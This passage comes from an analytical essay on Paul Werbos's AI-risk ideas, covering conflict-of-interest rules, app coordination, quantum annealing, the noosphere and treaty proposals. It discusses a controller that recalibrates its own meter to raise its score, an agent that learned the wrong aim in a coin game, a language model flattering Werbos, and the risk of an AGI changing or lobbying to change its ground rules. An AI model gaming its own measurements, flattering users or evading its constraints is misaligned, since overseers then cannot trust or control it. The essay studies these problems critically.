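A better argument for the conflict-of-interest rules needs no stability theorem. If a plant controller's U is a meter reading and the controller can recalibrate the meter, it can raise its score without improving the plant. A rule that keeps the controller from changing the meter prevents this. The rules are therefore sensible engineering, but this does not confirm that Werbos derived them from control theory. He has not abandoned that claim. In April 2026 he linked to the 1992 chapter again and attributed his pessimism about human survival to communications networks that violate "the most essential constraints".

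### Uncoordinated apps and values in words

After a dispute over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023, Werbos wrote that a statement by its head, Sam Altman, had shaken him most. As Werbos understood it, Altman had committed the company to many apps that would make money in the short term, with little effort to integrate them. Werbos had compared such apps to "a horde of locusts" earlier that year.

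Each app serves its own customers and ignores its effect on the others. If a million home batteries run software that buys electricity at the cheapest hour, they all start charging together and create a new peak in demand. Werbos wants a common system to coordinate the apps. This is consistent with his warning about central optimizers because the system's central calculation would use a U that comes from many people, as the grid market does.

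He also doubts that developers can make a system safe by describing good values. In his 2023 answers to the Millennium Project, he compared values that exist only as laws, regulations and wishes, and not in the architecture or algorithms, to "happy faces" painted on a killer drone. A written rule does nothing if no part of the machine uses it, but developers of language models have found ways to use written rules in training. Since 2022, Anthropic has trained models to judge and revise their own answers against written principles. Such training may work imperfectly, but it changes the models' weights.

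### Why he opposes caps and a slowdown

Werbos wrote in 2021 that capping the intelligence of machines is "no solution". A cap might stop progress at the dangerous stage of his "metal cockroaches". The fishing example partly supports this, since a simple controller can destroy the lake that one that plans further ahead would preserve.

He applied his bicycle comparison to more than slowing down, arguing that even failing to speed up "on the deep level" might be riskier. He objected to the rush to deploy low-intelligence systems, but he wants faster progress on the underlying theory and on systems that can coordinate the rest. In 2023 he described survival as a "minefield" problem, in which most paths end in sudden disaster, and argued that humanity needs better decision-making technology to find a safe one.

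Advocates of a pause can turn his minefield image against him, since people in a minefield should stop walking while they look for the mines. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules. They did not call for a halt to AI research in general, so work on stability theory could have continued.

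DHP's history also supports them. Werbos published the method in 1977 and, by his own account, did not learn how to fix its basic stability problems until 1990. If the most powerful designs can take 13 years to understand, there is a strong case for finishing the analysis before deployment. If U is wrong, a more intelligent system will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Werbos's best argument against a pause is that it would not stop machines already in service or rivals who refuse to join. This is a good argument if only some developers observe the pause, but much weaker if an agreement binds them all. Werbos himself campaigns for treaties.

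### Language models and the missing U

Werbos's scheme assumes that somebody chooses U and builds it in. He calls this an "absolute unavoidable reality" for true AGI and says that attempts to get around it only hide the choice and raise the risks. Today's most capable agents do not fit this scheme well. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with people's ratings, written principles and tasks that a program can score. The scores act as a U during training. After training, the model usually runs without them, and any aims it has are spread across billions of weights.

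Those aims may differ from the ones the developers rewarded. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent they had trained to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been explicit and correct, but the agent had learned a different aim. If a language model picks up the wrong aim in this way, its developers have no line of code where they can correct U.

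Werbos could reply that this proves his point, because the developers made a choice about values without being able to inspect the result. A system that kept measuring U while it worked might also detect that it was missing the coins. Some of his conflict-of-interest rules do not depend on a built-in U. For example, a company can stop an agent from approving its own payments, whatever aims the agent has learned. But his central remedy, getting U right and building it in, does not show how to give a language model the right aims.

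Werbos has said little about language models. In April 2026 he published a long exchange with the Chinese model DeepSeek, which another person had relayed to him. He wrote that he had used "less intelligent" language models for low-level tasks, and that he considered DeepSeek and DeepMind's system "far more truly intelligent" than the others he had seen. He based this on what he had heard and his own impression, and cited no test results.

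DeepSeek's text repeatedly praised Werbos, and its closing table listed "strong" agreement with him on four of six topics. Language models often produce flattering answers, partly because human raters tend to reward agreement, so the praise and agreement are weak evidence of independent judgment. In the same exchange, Werbos wrote that every intelligent system above the lowest level has components for action, understanding and evaluation. In 2023 he had insisted that nobody could escape the question "where does U come from?", but he never asked DeepSeek that question.

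## The internet redesign, quantum AGI and treaties he proposes

Werbos's alternative to the designs he fears is the sustainable intelligent internet (SII), a rebuilt internet that would coordinate people and machines through one open system. In April 2020 he wrote that it needs both a "brain" and an "immune system". The brain is the software that combines people's aims and directs the machines. The immune system consists of conflict-of-interest rules, which he traces to his work on stability, and the means of enforcing them.

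### An internet with an immune system

A rule in software gives little protection if an intruder can bypass it through a backdoor, a hidden way into a program or chip. In his 2023 answers to the Millennium Project, Werbos therefore asked for open tools that find and block backdoors. He also wanted the US National Security Agency to release technology descended from its "rainbow books", computer-security manuals from the 1980s and 1990s.

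Engineers have built small systems of this kind. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 had only about 8,700 lines of code. The proof also assumed that the chip worked correctly, so a backdoor in the chip could still compromise the system.

Making code open helps security, but it doesn't keep attackers out. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking half a second too long. Because the code was open, he could trace the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source tool common on Linux computers. The attacker had been able to join the project because it was open.

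Werbos also overstates the part chips have played so far. Werbos (2021), in *announcing tqua true quantum annealing*, blamed hardware backdoors for the theft of files on millions of people from the US Office of Personnel Management, but a congressional investigation found in 2016 that the intruders had used a contractor's login.

Werbos wants to build what he called in January 2022 "a new caste system for apps" on top of the secure base. A few privileged programs would enforce the conflict-of-interest rules, and all other programs would have to go through them. Operating systems already work this way within a single computer, where an ordinary program cannot write to another program's memory and has to go through the system's core instead. Across a network, a privileged program might stop a trading app from editing the official forecast that sets the price of its trades.

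Werbos also wants these programs to depend less on what people type and more on what devices sense directly. A flow meter, for example, can show that a pipe is dry when an official says the water is running. But attackers can fake sensor readings, so direct sensing needs several independent sensors. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, played back recordings of normal operation while the machines were breaking.

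Finally, the system must know which of its users are human. Otherwise one company could create a million artificial users and outvote everybody else. Werbos rejects the "very dangerous Borg like version" of registration that he says many people at Accenture favoured. He gives no design of his own, which is an important omission because a registry that can confirm who is human can also track people or shut them out.

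### Electricity markets as the model

He models the brain on the wholesale electricity market, and his figures for that market are roughly right. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees most of these markets, says regional operators serve about two thirds of US demand, close to his 70 percent. The operators generally recalculate each generator's output every five minutes, the low end of his range of five to fifteen.

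Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts. Plant A offers 100 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, plant B offers 100 at $30 and plant C offers 100 at $80. The operator's computer looks for the output that gives the greatest total benefit:

U = value of the power to buyers − cost of supplying it

It runs A at 100 and B at 50. The price is $30, the cost of one more megawatt-hour, and both plants receive it.

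If the line from A and B to the city can carry only 120 megawatts, the computer cuts B to 20 and orders 30 from C, which is inside the city. The price rises to $80 in the city and stays at $30 at the other end of the line. The offers, the demand and the limits of the wires determine these amounts, without anyone in government choosing them.

The owner of plant C now has a reason to cheat. The city cannot do without the plant, so the owner could ask for $500. Market rules let the operator replace such an offer with an estimate of the plant's real costs, and federal rules require the operator to be independent of the companies that trade. These rules are the closest things on the grid to Werbos's immune system. Werbos cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That law covers company accounts, but its ban on auditors selling most consulting services to the companies they audit is a good example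 of a conflict-of-interest rule.

In the 2020 post, Werbos credits market design with solving the Enron crisis, which he blames on deregulation. But California already had a designed market and an independent operator when Enron's traders exploited its rules in 2000 and 2001. The crisis eased after federal regulators limited prices across the western states. A designed market can still fail if its rules are poor, so it needs an authority that can change them quickly.

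The market also depends on things that the internet lacks. Electricity is a single product with a standard unit, and engineers can calculate how it flows. A system that ran hospitals, factories and weapons would have to compare health, privacy and safety, which have no common unit. The market's inputs also don't quite come from the "vast number of free and independent human actors" that Werbos describes, because most offers come from companies, and most households pay a fixed rate and never bid.

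A market can also fail when its prices work as designed. In February 2021, the Texas electricity price reached its limit of $9,000 per megawatt-hour during a winter storm. Power plants and gas wells had frozen, so the high price could not bring them back online, and more than four million homes and businesses lost power.

### The minefield problem

Werbos believes that even a well-designed SII would fail if it could think no better than people do. He describes survival as a nonconvex problem, in which a search that improves one step at a time can get stuck. In the invented example below, each position is a policy and each score is humanity's chance of surviving under it.

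| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 90 |

A search that starts at position 1 and moves only to a better neighbour stops at position 3, where both neighbours are worse, so it never finds the 90 percent at position 9. The zero at position 6 is a mine. A "needle in a haystack" is even harder to find, because the neighbours of the best position don't indicate that it is near.

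Ordinary computers have ways around this. One is to repeat the search from several starting points, since any search that begins at position 7 or beyond reaches position 9. Another is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse position. It accepts a loss of d points with probability e^(−d/T), where T is called the "temperature". Moving from position 3 to position 6 loses 30 points in total. If the program tries those three steps in a row, the probability that it accepts them all is about 5 percent when T is 10, but only about one in three million when T is 2. The program therefore starts with a high T and lowers it slowly.

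Werbos wants to use quantum AGI for problems with too many possible solutions to check one by one. A hundred yes-or-no decisions, for example, have more than 10³⁰ combinations. Quantum AGI would use quantum hardware for the searches that underlie learning, prediction and decision-making. In November 2023 he compared it to hiring "a million Schrodinger cats" to inspect a million haystacks at once, a million times faster than checking them one by one.

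The comparison overstates what a quantum computer can do. Quantum bits, or qubits, can hold many combinations at once, a state called superposition. Twenty qubits can hold about a million combinations, but reading them gives only one. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that would search a million unmarked haystacks in about 785 steps, against an average of 500,000 for an ordinary search. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum computer can do fundamentally better unless the problem has some structure to exploit. Werbos could reply that real problems have structure, but he would then have to show which structure his machine uses.

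He also says that quantum search would improve machine learning, because training a neural network is a nonconvex problem. It is nonconvex, but step-by-step methods already train networks with billions of weights very well, because a search with so many directions to move in seldom gets badly stuck.

The larger difficulty is that an optimizer can't search for the best option until somebody supplies the survival chances in the table, and nobody knows them. Werbos concedes that the goal of maximizing the probability of survival "requires further definition and refinement".

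### Thermal quantum annealing

A quantum annealer turns a problem into energy. Each bit uᵢ is either +1 or −1, and the user chooses the numbers h and J in

E = Σ hᵢuᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

With two bits, no h terms and J equal to 1, the energy is −1 if the bits differ and +1 if they match. A machine that settles at its lowest energy will therefore give two different bits. Real problems have thousands of J terms, and many of them conflict.

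In the 2021 post Werbos argues that the quantum annealers sold by the Canadian company D-Wave are not true quantum computers, because they move from one state to a better one by tunnelling through the barrier between them. His own design would hold all the combinations in superposition and let the surroundings draw off heat until the lowest-energy state remained. He argues that noise, which ruins most quantum calculations, matters little here because the machine does not need to preserve its starting state.

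The problem could be written into h and J, or a computer program could score each combination, though Werbos admits that the thermodynamics of this second version still needs new papers. In the most ambitious version, which he calls quantum annealing of things, a physical object such as an imported chip provides the scores.

The difference from existing machines is smaller than he suggests. D-Wave's annealers also start in superposition, and the company's documentation, *Annealing Implementation and Controls*, describes runs slow enough for the surroundings to keep the machine in thermal equilibrium. The phrase isn't new either. Mishra, Vinci and colleagues used it in the title of a 2014 conference talk, *Thermal Quantum Annealing on the D-Wave device*.

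Shedding heat does not guarantee the best answer either. Window glass is a liquid that cooled without reaching its lowest-energy arrangement, a crystal. An annealer can get stuck in the same way, and Werbos does not show how long his would take to escape.

Conventional annealing hardware has produced some good results. Abel, Blance and Spannowsky (2022), in *Quantum optimization of complex systems with a quantum annealer*, tested it on landscapes with two variables. Step-by-step methods often got trapped in false minima, simulated cooling did somewhat better, and the quantum annealer did much better than either. *Learning-Driven Annealing with Adaptive Hamiltonian Modification* reports that its method, run on a D-Wave machine with 5,580-qubit problems, found better answers in less time than several leading classical and quantum solvers. Kendon and Chancellor (2026), in *Quantum annealing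 and condensed matter physics*, describe how physicists can now use such hardware to study materials.

These results support Werbos's belief that annealers can help with nonconvex problems, but they do not test his design, and the best of them come from the kind of machine he considers inadequate. Evidence on learning is newer. *Quantum sequel of neural network training* reports an experiment on annealing platforms and says that nobody had previously presented experimental evidence that quantum computers help train neural networks.

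Werbos defined quantum AGI in a 2022 journal paper, "Quantum technology to expand soft computing", and then applied for a patent. He calls it his 2025 patent, but Patent Leaderboard's *Paul J. Werbos* lists its issue date as 15 October 2024. Patent examiners check that an invention is new, useful and adequately described. They do not normally ask for a working machine, and they do not measure its speed.

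Werbos claims "Millions-Fold More Power" in the title of his 2026 Budapest abstract, and in the text he says that "considerable evidence" shows how general the method is. He gives no device, test problem or running time. In an email about the patent, he wrote that simulations by others had proved the method in special cases. He also mentioned a slide deck for investors and a shortage of students who know enough quantum physics to do the next steps, so the project seems to be at an early stage.

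His boldest claim is that quantum annealing of things could put an aircraft into superposition and make the outcomes in which it crashes fade away. Physicists have put molecules of a few thousand atoms into superposition by isolating them in a vacuum. An airliner has around 10³⁰ atoms, and air molecules hit it constantly. Even in theory, the crash would not simply disappear. The total probability stays at 1, so a state that fades from one part of a quantum system passes into another.

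### The noosphere

Werbos links survival to the "noosphere", which he described in his 2019 paper as a dark-matter organism. He takes the word from Vladimir Vernadsky and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He wrote there that the noosphere connects human minds, and argued that something must carry the signals in remote viewing, the supposed ability to see distant places by psychic means. In 2021 he added that the noosphere's brain already uses quantum annealing and that people can do the same psychically.

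This has no scientific support. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity and have found no sign that it forms organisms or carries thoughts. The US government ended its remote-viewing programme in 1995, after a review found that it had never produced useful intelligence. Werbos relies partly on personal experience, though he asks for experiments and accepts that they might fail.

His proposals for open hardware, conflict-of-interest rules, market design and treaties do not depend on his theory of the noosphere. Neither does thermal quantum annealing, which engineers can judge by building it. Only the psychic version and the hope that a larger mind will help humanity depend on the theory.

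### Treaties, the UN and the cybersocial contract

In 2021 Werbos backed a campaign by Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project for a UN office on existential threats under the Security Council. Werbos wanted the office to have one division for climate and another for SII. In the 2022 discussion published by Project Save the World, Glenn described an office that would report regularly on strategic threats to civilization.

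By 2023 the plan had grown into a series of treaties, modelled on past disarmament talks. Werbos wanted the United States and China to take part from the start, and a Security Council division to address the dangers of AGI and connected devices. The members would agree on a common platform to replace the internet's basic protocols as the backbone for other apps. Engineers would write its specifications the way IEEE develops standards, but with more participants.

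He left the Millennium Project's question about enforcement unanswered. The United States and China can each veto Security Council action, so the council could not act against either. IEEE cannot enforce rules either, because companies can ignore its standards unless a law or a customer requires them. Glenn is more specific in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*. In one of his scenarios, auditors check every AGI continuously, and Interpol can freeze one that fails or has no licence. But he estimates that a treaty and a system to enforce it could take "ten, twenty, or more years", which may be too late on Werbos's ten-year horizon.

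The UN has taken smaller steps. It published a Global Risk Report in 2025, and that August the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military uses, and neither can inspect or stop a system. In May 2025 a panel that Glenn chaired for former presidents of the General Assembly recommended a special session on AGI and a study of a possible UN agency. The closest the United States and China came to Werbos's treaty was a November 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It did not include inspections or shared technology.

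Werbos's wider aim is a "cybersocial contract". A social contract, such as a constitution, lets people with different interests gain more by cooperating than by fighting. In April 2026 he wrote that new technology adds AGI systems as players, so the contract must now reconcile their interests with those of people, partly through the design of the internet. He wants to reach it through partial agreements, each closer to a Pareto optimum.

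But agreeing one step at a time is the kind of search that gets stuck in his minefield. If every step has to leave all parties better off, governments may stop at position 3. To reach position 9, some of them would have to accept a loss first and trust the others to compensate them later.

Werbos's best hope in 2026 was two new research centres that would bring all the necessary fields together. He named Budapest and Virginia as places with "interesting hope... maybe", and said they would need new partners and supporters. He also called UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, an essential player, although the United States had announced in July 2025 that it would leave. An earlier attempt had stalled. Werbos wrote that a friend had incorporated a foundation to promote SII, but its leader from industry died, and Werbos was too old to take over.

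### Who would control the platform

In 2023 Werbos called for "a single global integrative market or platform, unavoidable". If everybody depended on it, one faulty update could affect the whole world, as CrowdStrike's did on a smaller scale. Whoever controlled the privileged programs could also decide which people and devices took part. To address these risks, he proposes making the system open and international, with conflict-of-interest rules that bind its operators. But when the Millennium Project asked him how a treaty could prevent power from becoming more centralized, he left that question blank too.

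The US power grid, which Werbos uses as a model, is less centralized than his proposal. It has seven regional operators, and the 2021 grid failure in Texas did not black out the rest of the country. Werbos wrote that same year that if China and Russia cut their internet off from the West and then failed, the split "might in fact give us a chance to survive". He hoped this would not happen, but his reasoning also favours several linked systems over one.

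In an April 2023 email, Werbos (2023) called it a "terrible paradox" that humanity desperately needs quantum AGI, yet deploying it before the rest of SII "could give too much power to people unable to use it well". Quantum AGI would help attackers as well as defenders find backdoors.

He answers that countries should develop it openly and together. Openness would make secret misuse harder, but it would also give the method to everyone, including the people he worries about. In the same email, after doubting that China would cooperate, he called Western development "urgent and essential" to keep the balance of power, which is the same competitive reasoning he blames for the danger.

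His rules are also in tension with his view that controlling such systems is unrealistic. Werbos (2023), in *Response Submitted to NSF/TIP request for guidance on new roadmap*, wrote that superintelligence "WILL be built, one way or another", and hoped only that people could keep "at least a balance" with it. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish ground rules from commands. A grid operator's rules limit what power companies can do to one another without controlling what the companies want, and Werbos may want the same relationship with AGI.

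For that to work, the AGI must be unable to change the rules or persuade someone else to change them. Hardwiring makes changes harder, but Werbos also wants the contract to have as much "agility" as possible so it can respond to the unexpected. Someone must therefore have the power to amend it, and he does not say who.
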